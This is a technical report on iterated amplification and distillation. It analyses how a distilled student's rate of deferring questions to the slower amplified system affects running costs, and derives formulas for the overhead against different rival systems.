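# Deferral rate and the cost competitiveness of iterated amplification and distillation

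## Iterated amplification and a student that can hand questions back

Iterated amplification and distillation (IDA) is a method for training a machine-learning model on questions that people cannot answer well or grade with confidence. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, introduced it as a way to keep AI systems in line with human intentions on tasks beyond human ability. The method alternates between amplification and distillation. During amplification, a slow process called the *amplified system* splits a question into easier parts, gives each part to a copy of the current model and combines the answers. A person may direct this system. During distillation, a faster model called the *student* learns to give the combined answer in a single call (one run of the model on one input). The next round of amplification uses copies of the improved student.

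The student saves time and money because one call to it replaces many. But a student that imitates imperfectly will get some questions wrong, so its designers may prefer to let it pass hard or high-stakes questions back to the amplified system even after release. Each question it passes back adds back part of the cost that distillation removed. Whether the scheme can still compete on price with conventionally built AI systems then depends on how often the student defers and how much each deferral costs.

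Ordinary training needs either correct answers to copy or a score to improve, and some tasks have neither. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. A model could imitate human judgements, but those may be far from the best possible, and evidence of how well a transport system worked takes ten years to arrive. A person can still break the comparison into smaller questions, such as how useful each design is, what it would cost and what might go wrong. In the paper's method, a human expert, H, does this, and copies of the model, X, answer the sub-questions. X then learns to predict the answer that H and the copies reached together. At the start X answers at random, so H in effect works alone. X learns the simplest answers first, which makes H's next answers slightly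 better, and X learns from these in turn. To reduce H's work, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it replaces H in producing most of the training data.

### One round of the method

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explain the two steps with a toy example that they never implemented, in which a model that can already add learns to multiply large numbers. People give it the answers to the easiest problems (single-digit products and multiplication by ten) and demonstrations of how to split a harder product into easier ones. These answers and demonstrations correspond to the base case and the recursive step of a recursive algorithm.

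Now take 384 × 19, and suppose the model learned in earlier rounds to answer products such as 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 directly. One round then runs as follows.

1. The model splits 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, as the demonstrations taught it to.
2. Two further calls to the model return 5,700 and 1,596.
3. Another call adds these and returns 7,296.
4. The question and its answer, 7,296, go into a training set with many others of the same kind, and training adjusts the model until it gives such answers in one call.

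Steps 1 to 3 are amplification and take four calls if the same model also splits the question and adds the results. Step 4 is distillation, after which the same question takes one call. In a later round, 384 × 19 can be one part of a larger problem, and if all goes well, the model eventually answers 79,332 × 2,927 in a single call.

The model produced the training target 7,296 itself, which is why the method can go beyond what its teachers can label. The drawback is that if step 2 had produced a wrong value instead of 5,700, nothing would have kept the error out of the training set. The method also assumes that people can show how to split every hard task into slightly easier ones, which Evans and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption.

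### Why the tree has to go

Without distillation, 384 × 19 breaks into six partial products (300 × 10, 300 × 9, 80 × 10 and so on), some of which need a further step or two. That is manageable, and even 79,332 × 2,927, split digit by digit, gives only twenty. Decomposition in general scales much worse than multiplication, and Evans and colleagues warn that the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

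Ought, a non-profit, studied how far people can solve problems in small isolated steps. In a 2018 talk on its Factored Cognition project, it described a tree of question-answerers that gains one level with each round of amplification. After n rounds the tree's size is on the order of 2ⁿ, so ten levels need about a thousand question-answerers and thirty levels need about a billion.

Distillation keeps the tree from growing. Once a student can reproduce the answers of a small tree, the next amplified system needs only one worker at the top and a few students below, each standing in for a whole tree. Christiano and colleagues therefore performed a single step of decomposition in each iteration, then discarded the decomposition and kept only the question and the final answer. If everything works, the finished student approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H in a single call.

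To make an exponentially large task tractable, a model has to replace entire subtrees, not just individual steps. Ought considered a model that takes over 90 per cent of the human actions in such a tree and concluded that the task would remain out of reach. If the tree doubles at each level, removing 90 per cent of the actions is equivalent to trimming a little over three levels, so a thirty-level tree would still need about a hundred million human actions.

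Decompositions in practice have been much smaller than this but still expensive. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which describes a workflow for building and debugging decomposition programs with language models, counts even some programs with hundreds of model calls as fairly simple. It lists distillation among the future work that could make decompositions "more cost-competitive with end-to-end execution", meaning asking a model directly for the answer.

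However, no model can in general compress an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call, as Evans and colleagues note. A small, simple neural network, for example, cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even from correct answers. They compare distillation to AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. Its network distils an enormous search through possible moves and plays impressively by human standards, though not perfectly, and the program is stronger still when it also searches during the match. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the student was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from, because that system kept improving as the student learned.

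The size of the student matters too. *AgentArk* (2026) distils the joint reasoning of several language-model agents into a single model. A student with 8 billion parameters improved modestly as the number of teaching agents rose from 5 to 10 and then 20. A student with 0.6 billion parameters gained nothing from more than 5 agents and sometimes got worse, so more amplification will not necessarily close the gap between teacher and student.

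### The fast-and-slow proposal

An obvious option is to keep both the fast but fallible student and the slower, more reliable amplified system. Evans and colleagues outlined this under the heading "IDA, Fast and Slow" as a proposal for others to take up, and were not working on it themselves. For each input, the system runs the fast process, a single call to a neural network. It then decides whether to run the slow process as well, which makes at most n calls to the same network. The aim is to balance the slow process's greater accuracy against a penalty for time or computing power, which the designer specifies as part of the problem.

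They suggest two ways to train the decision. The first is end-to-end training, which runs both the student and the amplified system on every training input so that the combined system can learn from experience when the slower answer is worth the extra time. The second uses calibrated confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. If the student is calibrated, the system can keep its confident answers and call the amplified system for the rest.

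End-to-end training runs the slow process on every training example, but it can identify questions on which the amplified system does no better than the student, so that deferring would be wasteful. Reading off the student's confidence takes almost no extra compute, but confidence measures only how likely the student is to be wrong. It also has to be reliable. Ought had already pointed out that a model imitating people must know when to abstain, with very few false positives, because mistakes accumulate when one step feeds the next. Ought's own attempt to predict slow human judgments had made little progress at that point.

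Adaptive computation can save money both during training and after deployment. During training, if the student already answers some class of problems perfectly, the amplified system does not need to produce more examples of that class, which lowers the cost of building the student. After deployment, the system has a limited budget for users' questions and should spend more of it on the harder ones. Questions handed back by the finished product concern only this second kind of saving. The decision to call the amplified system after deployment sets the running cost, which recurs with every question.

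In 2019 it was unclear whether a clever decision rule was needed. Evans and colleagues observe that AlphaZero spent a fixed proportion of its remaining time on each move, regardless of the position on the board. They therefore wanted any adaptive scheme compared with a fixed amount of computation and with simple rules of thumb for using more computation on hard cases.

### Deferral, cascades and routers

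Later work on language models uses the term *deferral*, or escalation, for handing a question from a cheap model to an expensive one. Here, the student defers to the amplified system. The *deferral rate*, d, is the share of questions handed over. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses a common deferral rule as a threshold, λ. Let c(q) be the cheap model's confidence on question q, between 0 and 1. If c(q) ≥ λ, the cheap model's answer is used; otherwise the question goes to the expensive model. Raising λ either increases d or leaves it unchanged.

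A *cascade* lets the cheap model answer first and calls an expensive one only if that answer looks unreliable. A *router* picks a model based only on the question. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a router can choose from a broad pool of models but cannot switch models after an answer comes back, while a conventional cascade can reconsider an answer but cannot freely choose which model comes next. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) classifies FrugalGPT as a cascade and RouteLLM as a router. Mixtures are common, and the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes systems in which a classifier chooses the starting model and a threshold then triggers escalation.

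By these definitions, the fast-and-slow proposal is a cascade, because the student answers every question before the system decides whether to defer. If the student could recognise questions it can't answer and defer them without trying, the system would be a router and would avoid a model call whose answer is discarded.

### Who has measured a deferral rate

Researchers have implemented amplification, distillation and deferral separately, but seven years after the proposal, no published system appears to combine them in the way Evans and colleagues described and report how often it defers.

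Some systems use distillation without deferral. In *Overtaught, Underlearned* (2026) and *AgentArk*, the teacher is a group of language models working together. Repeating their discussion for every question would take too much compute, so a student learns from it and then answers alone, unable to hand questions back to the group.

Other systems defer without distilling. In *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), one model answers first, and several models debate only if its confidence is at or below a threshold. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports a deferral rate of 14 per cent for a similar system that works out how the parts of an argument relate to each other. A confidence gate confined debate to the samples on which the initial model was least certain. Debate helped where that model was unsure, but where it was confident, debate changed 49 predictions, 62 per cent of them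 for the worse. In this case, deferring less both improved the answers and reduced computation. But the model that answers first in these systems has not learned from the debates, and a distilled student might need them less often.

The closest cases combine imitation with deferral but have a single large model as the teacher. In *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024) placed two small models below GPT-3.5 Turbo and trained them continuously on its answers. On film reviews, all of the first 160 went to the large model; by about the four-thousandth, only 30 per cent did. On a hate-speech dataset the rate fell below 10 per cent. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, the saving was only 17 to 20 per cent, so roughly four claims in five still went to the large model. These rates partly reflect the experimenters' choices, since they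 tuned each run to a budget of calls to the large model. Even so, the differences between tasks matter because IDA is meant for questions that are hard to answer, and those resemble fact-checking more than judging whether a reviewer liked a film.

Wu and colleagues adapted the weak model through its prompt, without changing its parameters. When the strong model resolved a deferred question, it also wrote a short reusable strategy, which the system added to the weak model's prompt when similar questions came up. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematical word problems with many variants of each, the strong model handled 31 per cent of questions, compared with 59 per cent in a standard cascade. On questions about NASA's history, which lack such variants, the rate fell only from 27 to 23 per cent.

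The evidence on deferral rates therefore comes from cascades. In both of these experiments, the expensive step is a single answer from one model, whereas in IDA it would be a tree of calls, perhaps with a person at the top.

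## Choosing the rival the scheme must match

Whether a deferral rate is affordable depends on what a buyer could use instead. A system that passes one question in twenty to a slow tree of model calls may look expensive next to a model that never defers, and very cheap next to a human specialist. Some disagreements about the cost of IDA have arisen because people had different rivals in mind.

### Why an alignment method has to be cheap

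Christiano's own standard, set out in 2017, was how much developers give up to avoid building an unsafe AI system. Avoiding one is easy in itself, he pointed out, because they can always build a spreadsheet instead. Ideally developers would give up nothing, and the safe system would be as capable and efficient as the best AI anyone could build by any means. It would need no extra engineering for each field of use and not much more data or computing power, and developers could keep using whatever techniques they liked.

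His more exact version allows for some cost. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources that goes to alignment, including research and the extra cost of running the system, falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. The total amount spent on alignment can still grow. For example, if alignment costs equal the square root of total spending, a developer who spends 100 units spends 10 of them on alignment, or 10 per cent, while one who spends 10,000 units spends 100, or 1 per cent.

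This standard is hard to meet with a student that defers. If every new generation of student defers the same share of its questions, and a consultation always costs the same multiple of a student call, consultations will always take up the same share of the running cost. That share falls only if students defer less often or consultations get cheaper relative to calls. A scheme could therefore pass Christiano's test with a high deferral rate that is falling, but not with a low one that never falls.

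Christiano sets this standard mainly because developers have to choose to use the method. Anyone who adopts an expensive safe method alone is at a disadvantage, and the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could require safe methods, but Christiano thinks such rules are already hard to enforce within one country and would be much harder to enforce between countries, since a country that held back its own AI industry could fall behind a less careful one. He expects society to accept some loss of efficiency, but the larger the loss, the harder it is to get everyone to agree to it.

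He also worried about wishful thinking. It is easy to see when a method is plausibly competitive but very hard to judge how far behind an uncompetitive one will fall, so people can easily persuade themselves that the gap will be tolerable. This argument is weaker for deferral than for a method that rules out a whole training technique, because a developer can count how many questions a student hands over and measure what each consultation costs, at least after the system is running, whereas nobody knows in advance how much competitiveness they will lose by giving up a technique.

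Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that requirements this strict did not seem necessary for a good outcome. Christiano aimed for something known to be sufficient and planned to relax the requirements only if he found a fundamental obstacle. Shah worried that the requirements might be impossible to meet without anyone being able to tell, and that researchers could then spend years on work that turns out to be useless. On robustness, for example, researchers might keep failing to build a system that they know to be secure, while the systems people actually train turn out never to fail catastrophically. Shah was somewhat hesitant about this view because it rests on pessimism about what conceptual thinking can discover, and such thinking had been very important in a few cases he knew of.

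Shah's doubt also applies to cost. Researchers might hold out for a method with almost no overhead when customers would have paid 20 per cent more for a reliable one. Christiano's argument gives a good reason to keep the cost low, but it does not show when a method becomes too expensive to use. That depends on how strong the competition is and what competitors compete on.

### When the running cost decides the contest

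Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished three senses in which an AI system can be competitive. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks at least about as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or operate than its rivals, and date-competitive if developers can create it sooner than its rivals or not much later. He found that alignment researchers usually used the word to mean performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both.

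Kokotajlo judged IDA decently date-competitive but "not as cost-competitive or performance-competitive". This is weak evidence that the scheme is expensive, because he called his comments on safety proposals "mere hot takes", gave no figures, and did not specify whether he meant the cost of training the system or of running it. He rated value learning, which trains the best existing AI systems to have human values, as pretty cost-competitive because he saw it as an add-on that would sacrifice little.

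His scenarios are more useful than his verdict. He made up three of them to show how the distinctions work, without claiming they were the most likely futures.

In the scenario he calls FOOM, an AI system reaches a level at which its performance rises and its costs fall very fast, giving its owner a decisive advantage. Finishing first therefore matters most, and a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. IDA's cost is only a minor problem in this scenario, because the first project able to build such a system could probably attract enormous investment, for example through nationalisation, and spend it on alignment.

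In Gradual Economic Takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the world economy over several decades, and no single person, group or AI system holds most of the power. The designs that spread are the ones that best combine performance and low cost, and timing hardly matters. In Final Conflict, several powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the cleverest strategy wins. The factions badly need capable AI advisers and care much less about their cost.

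Deferral would hurt most in the gradual takeover, where AI systems answer huge numbers of routine questions and buyers can easily switch to a cheaper supplier. In the final conflict, a faction might let its adviser consult the amplified system on every important question if that improved the advice. In the FOOM scenario, the deferral rate would matter mainly if waiting for consultations slowed the project.

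An unaligned rival can cut corners that an aligned system will not. Kokotajlo also reasoned that if this gains the rival little, it is a worry only under extremely intense competition. But competition on cost and performance may well be most intense when the date does not matter, because given enough time many designs appear and minor differences outweigh luck. On this reasoning, an overhead of a few per cent could be harmless in a short race but decisive over several decades.

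Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguished between competitiveness in making a system and in using it. Training competitiveness concerns whether a team with a reasonable lead over others could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness concerns whether the finished product would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger's performance competitiveness seems broader than Kokotajlo's, since a product that was too expensive to run would not do those jobs, however good its answers were.

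Hubinger hardly mentions the cost of answering a question after release when he applies these tests to imitative amplification, the version of IDA in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult it. On training, he asks whether imitation provides a rich enough signal for the model to learn efficiently. He thinks it probably does for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. He adds that training could become uncompetitive if the models are so opaque that they rarely pass the safety inspections between rounds. On the finished product, he asks whether a huge tree of people consulting each other could solve the problems that matter. It could not if they require flashes of insight that the tree cannot reproduce.

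In a footnote, Hubinger describes a kind of deferral in which the model stands in for the person in some amplification steps, either a fixed share of the time or more often when it is confident. This lowers the cost of training the student but not the cost of running it, so a scheme could be affordable to train and still be too expensive to use.

### The case for equal running costs

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme, gives the simplest version of the hopeful view. Christiano wanted IDA systems to need no more time and resources at runtime (when people use the finished system) than systems trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Cotra called this "a reasonable expectation" because the finished agent is just another trained model, although an unusual procedure set its weights,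 the numbers that training adjusts. Running a model of a given size takes the same amount of arithmetic whatever method set its weights. She hoped such systems would match the state of the art at runtime, provided that any unlearned parts, such as search or logic, did not slow them down.

Cotra left the cost of training open, and later estimates are mostly guesswork. Shah suspected that Christiano would call IDA plausibly competitive with reinforcement learning that uses a fixed reward, because the additional human effort could be a small fraction of the total. He found it very hard to predict how IDA would compare with training a language model in the style of GPT-2. A participant in another discussion was much more pessimistic. He imagined OpenAI trying to build a general AI system as fast as it could, and gave only a 10 per cent chance that an aligned IDA version would take at most five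 times as long, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. He didn't base these numbers on a model, and they estimate how long the system takes to build, not what it costs to answer a question.

In 2018 Christiano offered cash prizes for criticisms of his scheme. In the thread that followed, Wei Dai, who won the largest prize, quoted Cotra and argued that IDA could at best be aligned or achieve state-of-the-art performance, but not both. Breaking tasks into small pieces is supposed to keep the system safe, because each worker sees too little of the input for a harmful message to mislead it. But some skills are lost when a task is split up. One example in the thread was translation, where much of what a good translator knows is hard to spell out as a series of steps. A rival that used larger pieces could keep the skill and perform better.

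Christiano answered that he was only trying to compete with a particular set of techniques. For each powerful way of building AI, he wanted to find a safe counterpart that works nearly as well. At the time he was working on model-free reinforcement learning, which learns what to do without a model for planning ahead, and on reinforcement learning methods like AlphaZero's, which also search through possible futures. A developer who would have used one of these could use the safe counterpart instead. A developer with another source of power, such as data that might teach the system harmful behaviour, would have to handle that danger separately.

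He applied the same limit to whatever a trained system might later learn. A powerful agent could eventually learn to do almost anything, including designing a different kind of AI, but the safe counterpart only has to match the learning algorithm that produced the agent.

Wei Dai could see no clear line between the thinking an agent has learned to do and another AI technique the agent is running internally. Christiano's limit is a sensible way to divide up research, but Dai's objection holds for commercial competition, because customers compare finished products and have no reason to care which technique made the cheaper one. Matching one training algorithm would not show that IDA could compete with the others on the market.

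Wei Dai then restated his objection as a problem about insight. People often solve a hard problem when an idea suddenly comes to them. They cannot observe the mental search that produced the idea, so they cannot break that search into steps and delegate them. Christiano replied that the amplification step could do the searching. Wei Dai thought this would be exponentially slow.

William Saunders, another of the prizewinners, responded that the search could be done in stages. For example, finding a string of 20 binary digits that meets some condition takes up to 1,048,576 attempts by brute force. If earlier rounds have produced a student that, given the first ten digits, can find the rest in one call or report that no completion exists, the amplified system needs at most 1,024 calls, one for each possible first half. The next student trains on the results and, if training succeeds, finds all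 20 digits in a single call. Saunders expected each student to learn which parts of the search to skip, so that deeper searches would take less computation than brute force.

Saunders then separated what the developer pays to distill the agent (the training cost) from what the developer pays each time someone uses it (the runtime cost). All the searching happens during training, so he concluded that the distilled agent can run as cheaply as an unaligned agent built with the same algorithm.

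Wei Dai doubted that shortcuts learned on small problems would help with larger ones. Suppose the student has learned to predict a string's first digit from the question, which halves its search. An amplified system facing a longer string might split the task into strings that begin with 0 and strings that begin with 1. The shortcut is useless for both parts because the first digit is already fixed, and the student cannot inspect itself to pass on what it has learned. Saunders suggested also training the student to estimate how likely a partial string is to lead to a solution, so that the amplified system could try the more promising half first. This would speed up the average search but not the worst case. Saunders conceded that there might be a range of capability in which an unaligned agent could solve a problem that an aligned one could not.

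That dispute is about whether the student can become good enough. The conclusion about running costs also assumes that the student works alone after release. If two models of the same size each answer every question in one call, they cost the same to run. A student that consults the amplified system has the added cost of calls that its unaligned twin never makes. If a consultation costs as much as 100 student calls, deferring one question in a hundred doubles the running cost, not counting the cost of deciding which questions to defer. Saunders's argument therefore gives equal running costs only at a deferral rate of zero.

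At that rate the two models could still differ in quality. A developer whose student is not accurate enough can accept the mistakes, train a larger model whose calls cost more, or let the student defer. Saunders and two co-authors later proposed deferral in the fast-and-slow proposal. The idea had also come up in discussions of Christiano's scheme, when someone asked whether the distilled agent was supposed to consult its overseer at runtime. The reply was that the agent might have to act alone if the overseer was unavailable, but that being able to ask could make the problem easier.

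### The same model, a reasoning model or a human expert

The strictest rival is the same model without consultation. This could be the student with deferral switched off, or the unaligned twin in Saunders's argument. It answers every question in one call, so all of the scheme's consultations count as overhead. Developers deciding whether to let a student defer and anyone applying Christiano's standard should use this comparison, because it isolates the overhead of the additional care.

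This comparison can be unfair to the scheme as a guide to what customers will buy. On the questions that a well-designed student defers, the rival is cheaper only because it gives an answer that is probably wrong, so it is not doing the same work. The comparison is fair only if the rival's cost includes the cost of those mistakes, or if customers cannot tell good answers from bad ones and choose on price alone.

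For most buyers in 2026, a more realistic rival is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate working before it answers and can write more when a question is hard. Because this rival already uses extra computing power on hard questions, the scheme's overhead is only what it uses beyond that. The overhead could be small or even negative at a deferral rate that looks prohibitive next to a model that answers in one short call.

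Christiano's choice of targets already raised the same issue. A model-free agent can pick an action with a single call to its network, so an IDA system competing with it has no spare compute for consultations. AlphaZero searches before every move, so a competing IDA system could use as much compute on consultations as AlphaZero uses on search and cost no more to run.

However, the student can be a reasoning model too. If it reasons as long as its rival on every question and also defers some of them, both systems bear the cost of reasoning, and the consultations again only add to the scheme's cost. The scheme gains from this comparison only if deferral replaces some of the reasoning the rival does, for instance if the student answers easy questions briefly and defers hard ones without working on them for long. Matching the rival is harder still if the amplified system includes a person, because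 the person must be paid a wage, while the reasoning model's additional cost is computing time, which may get cheaper.

A human expert is the right rival for an organisation deciding whether to automate work it now pays people to do. Of the three rivals, the expert is the easiest to beat on price. Even a system that defers half its questions to a person who spends a few minutes on each could cost much less than a specialist who spends an hour on every question. But other AI systems may be cheaper still, so beating the expert on price does not show that the scheme could compete with them. There is also no expert to compare it with on the tasks beyond human ability that IDA is meant for.

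A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rival matters. Suppose a student call costs 1 cent, a consultation costs 1 dollar and the student defers 5 per cent of its questions. If deciding when to defer costs nothing, the average question costs 1 cent for the student plus 5 cents for consultations, or 6 cents in total. The rivals' prices in the table below are also hypothetical, and the table assumes that all the answers are equally good.

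| Rival | Rival's cost per question | Scheme's cost compared with the rival's | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no consultation | 1 cent | 6 times as much | Whether to let the student defer |
| Reasoning model | 5 cents on average | 1.2 times as much | Which AI system to buy |
| Human expert | 30 dollars | One five-hundredth | Whether to automate the work |

At these prices, a student that answers 95 per cent of questions itself still costs six times as much to run as the same model without consultation. The scheme would cost about a thirtieth as much as the human expert even if the student deferred every question.

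## Writing down the cost per question

If we measure cost in student calls instead of cents, that example becomes a formula that works at any price level. The formulas below are original to this report and don't come from the IDA literature, although papers on cascades use the same form.

### When the student answers first

Let one student call cost 1 unit. The *price ratio*, A, is the cost of one consultation in these units, so A is 100 when a call costs 1 cent and a consultation costs 1 dollar. The *gate cost*, g, is the cost of deciding whether to defer a question.

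Now send 1,000 questions to a student that always answers first. Its calls cost 1,000 units and the decisions cost 1,000g. The amplified system handles 1,000d questions at A units each, which adds 1,000dA. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives the average cost per question:

C = 1 + g + dA

In the example, this is 1 + 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units, or 6 cents. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), a paper on accuracy guarantees for cascades, gives the expected cost of a two-model cascade as c₁ + c₂ − c₂p. The prices of the cheap and expensive models are c₁ and c₂, and p is the share of questions on which the cascade keeps the cheap model's answer. Dividing by c₁ and replacing p with 1 − d gives 1 + dA, which is the same formula when the gate costs nothing.

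The formula assumes that each deferred question leads to exactly one consultation, and that nobody checks the result or asks again. It also assumes that the price per consultation does not depend on the number of consultations. This would be false for a team on standby, because their wages continue when no questions arrive.

A must be the average price of consultations on the questions the student defers, because those questions may be longer than the rest. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, show how badly an average over all questions can mislead. In their example, the expensive model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one for the same amount of text and handles 2 per cent of requests. If all requests are equally long, the average request costs about 1.5 times as much as a cheap call. If the 2 per cent are 100 times as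 long as the others, each costs 2,500 times as much as an ordinary cheap call, and the average rises to about 51 times.

C covers only the cost of producing answers. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add a price for each second of delay and each mistake. For medical note-taking, they suggest that a mistake probably costs more than $100 and a minute's delay perhaps $1. For a shop's search engine, a mistake might cost only $1, but customers leave if results take even a fraction of a second longer. A system with a low C can therefore still be a poor choice if it is often wrong or slow.

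### When a router decides beforehand

With a router, the student makes calls only for the share of questions it keeps, 1 − d:

C = g + (1 − d) + dA

With the same gate cost and deferral rate, the router costs d units less per question than the cascade, because it avoids the student answers that the cascade throws away. The saving is at most the cost of one student call per question. In the example, the router lowers the cost from 6 units to 5.95, so the choice between the two designs hardly affects the total cost unless A is small.

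The gate cost can matter much more. Elbakoury and colleagues work through a hypothetical service with three models, where a call to the smallest costs 0.06 cents. Taking that call as one unit, asking a small model to classify a question before routing it costs 0.11 units, and a simple automatic check on an answer costs 0.05. But if a mid-priced model judges every answer, each judgement costs 10 units, so the service spends at least 11 units per question even without escalating.

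Elbakoury and colleagues also measured the cost of checking on 1,319 mathematical word problems. GPT-6 Luna answered first, a second call to Luna rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol took over when the rating was too low. Sending everything to Sol cost 2.19 times as much as using the cascade. Without counting the confidence checks, the ratio would have been 2.70, so the checks made up about 19 per cent of the cascade's cost. This was one benchmark and one pair of models, but it shows that using another model call as the gate can add substantially to the cost.

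*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) avoids this cost by taking confidence scores from the same call that generates the answer, for example from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. It leaves out methods that need more calls, such as comparing several answers from the model, because they add to the cost that a cascade is meant to reduce. Relying on a single call corresponds to g = 0 in the formula.

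### How much deferral a budget allows

The *overhead* is the extra cost per question compared with a named rival. Against the same model without consultation, which costs 1 unit, a student that always answers first has an overhead of C − 1, or g + dA. Let t be the largest overhead that the developer or the market will accept. The deferral rate must then satisfy

d ≤ (t − g)/A

A router avoids the student calls that would be discarded, so its limit is (t − g)/(A − 1). The difference is negligible once A reaches 100.

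Christiano suggests two values for t in *AI control on cheap*, an Arbital essay in which he argues that aligned systems could be very efficient. He suspects that it would be acceptable for aligned AI to be "10% more expensive or maybe even twice as expensive". He bases this on a judgement about how well society can coordinate, not on market data. The table below applies both figures with a free gate.

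| Price ratio A | Highest deferral rate for 10% overhead | Highest deferral rate for 100% overhead | Cost per question at a deferral rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 1.1 units |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 2 units |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 11 units |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 101 units |

A gate that costs 0.05 units uses half of a 10 per cent budget and so halves every rate in the second column. A gate that costs 0.11 units, like the classifier above, exceeds the budget by itself, so no deferral rate is low enough to stay within it.

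The table also shows why it is not enough to require that the student answer most questions itself. At A = 2, this requirement is too strict, since a student that defers half its questions costs 2 units per question, which is within the looser of Christiano's two figures. At A = 1,000, it is far too lenient. A student that answers 99 per cent of questions itself costs 11 units per question, and keeping the overhead within 10 per cent requires it to answer 99.99 per cent. The overhead depends on the product dA, and consultations cost as much as all the student's own calls when d = 1/A.

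Real cascades can have modest overheads. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) tested cascades on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. On 60 of these questions, Anthropic's small Haiku model alone cost 0.666 dollars per thousand questions. Passing every question that Haiku failed to answer to a GPT model raised this to 0.796 dollars, an overhead of about 19 per cent. But the expensive step was a single call to another model. A tree of calls would raise A, and therefore the overhead at the same deferral rate.

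Christiano aims for an overhead that does not grow with the difficulty of the problem or the ability of the AI. Deferral achieves this only if d falls as fast as A rises. If harder questions need trees ten times as large, the student has to defer a tenth as often to keep its overhead constant, even though those questions are probably harder for it.

### Converting a saving into an overhead

Papers on cascades usually compare the cost with that of sending every question to the expensive system. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), for example, reports that three cascades for marking educational assessments cut costs by 76, 49 and 81 per cent by this measure. Since the expensive system costs A units per question, the saving is

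S = 1 − C/A

Rearranging gives C = A(1 − S), and subtracting the 1 unit that a student-only rival would cost gives

overhead = A(1 − S) − 1

If A = 20, d = 20 per cent and the gate is free, the average question costs 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units. This is 75 per cent less than the 20 units the expensive system would cost, and 400 per cent more than the 1 unit the student would cost alone.

Converting a saving into an overhead therefore requires the price ratio, A. A saving of 76 per cent corresponds to an overhead of 20 per cent if A is 5, but 380 per cent if A is 20. The problem gets worse as consultations become more expensive. For a student that answers first, the saving is S = 1 − d − (1 + g)/A. When A is large, the last term is close to zero and the saving depends almost entirely on the deferral rate, d. At a deferral rate of 1 per cent, raising A from 1,000 to 10,000 leaves the saving at about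 99 per cent but increases the overhead from about 1,000 to 10,000 per cent.

The saving is the right measure for someone who would otherwise send every question to the amplified system, and by that measure the scheme is easy to justify. Elbakoury and colleagues show that a cascade of two models beats the expensive model alone if the share of answers it accepts from the cheap model exceeds the cheap model's price divided by the expensive one's. With a free gate, 1 − d must exceed 1/A, so at A = 1,000 the student needs to answer just over one question in a thousand. One result in *Conformal Cascade* uses an even easier test, comparing the cascade with running both models on every question. The cascade costs less than that as soon as it accepts a single answer from the cheap model. Neither test shows whether the scheme can compete with a model that never defers.

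### A rival that spends more on hard questions

Zellinger and Thomson give evidence that a reasoning model is the realistic competitor for a lot of professional work. On difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, reasoning models were worth their higher price once a mistake cost more than 1 cent, assuming delay cost nothing. When waiting time was priced at 10 dollars a minute, that threshold rose to 10 dollars.

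Let R be the average cost of a question for this rival, measured in student calls. The overhead becomes C/R − 1. Suppose the rival spends 1 unit on 90 per cent of questions and 20 units on the hardest 10 per cent, so that R = 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. If the student still answers every question in one short call before deferring, the limit on its deferral rate is

d ≤ ((1 + t)R − 1 − g)/A

With t at 10 per cent, a free gate and A = 1,000, the limit is about 0.22 per cent. This is 22 times as high as against the one-call rival, but still covers only about one in 46 hard questions. The student would have to answer each of the other 45 in a single short call, as well as a rival that uses 20 units per hard question. To defer every hard question and stay within the budget, the scheme would need consultations that use no more than about 22 units, roughly what the rival uses for its own reasoning.

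The student could instead reason for as long as the rival does before deciding whether to defer. The cost is then R + g + dA, and the limit on d falls to (tR − g)/A, or 0.029 per cent at A = 1,000. This is still above the original 0.01 per cent, because the same extra spending is a smaller percentage of a larger cost.

Elbakoury and colleagues show the same dilution for savings. In their hypothetical three-model service, a router cuts the cost 10.8-fold compared with sending every question to the best model. If the hardest 2 per cent of questions are three times as long as the rest, the reduction shrinks to 7.9-fold. The best model handles those questions in either case, so their extra length adds the same amount to both bills. A percentage saving or overhead can therefore shrink while the difference in dollars stays the same.

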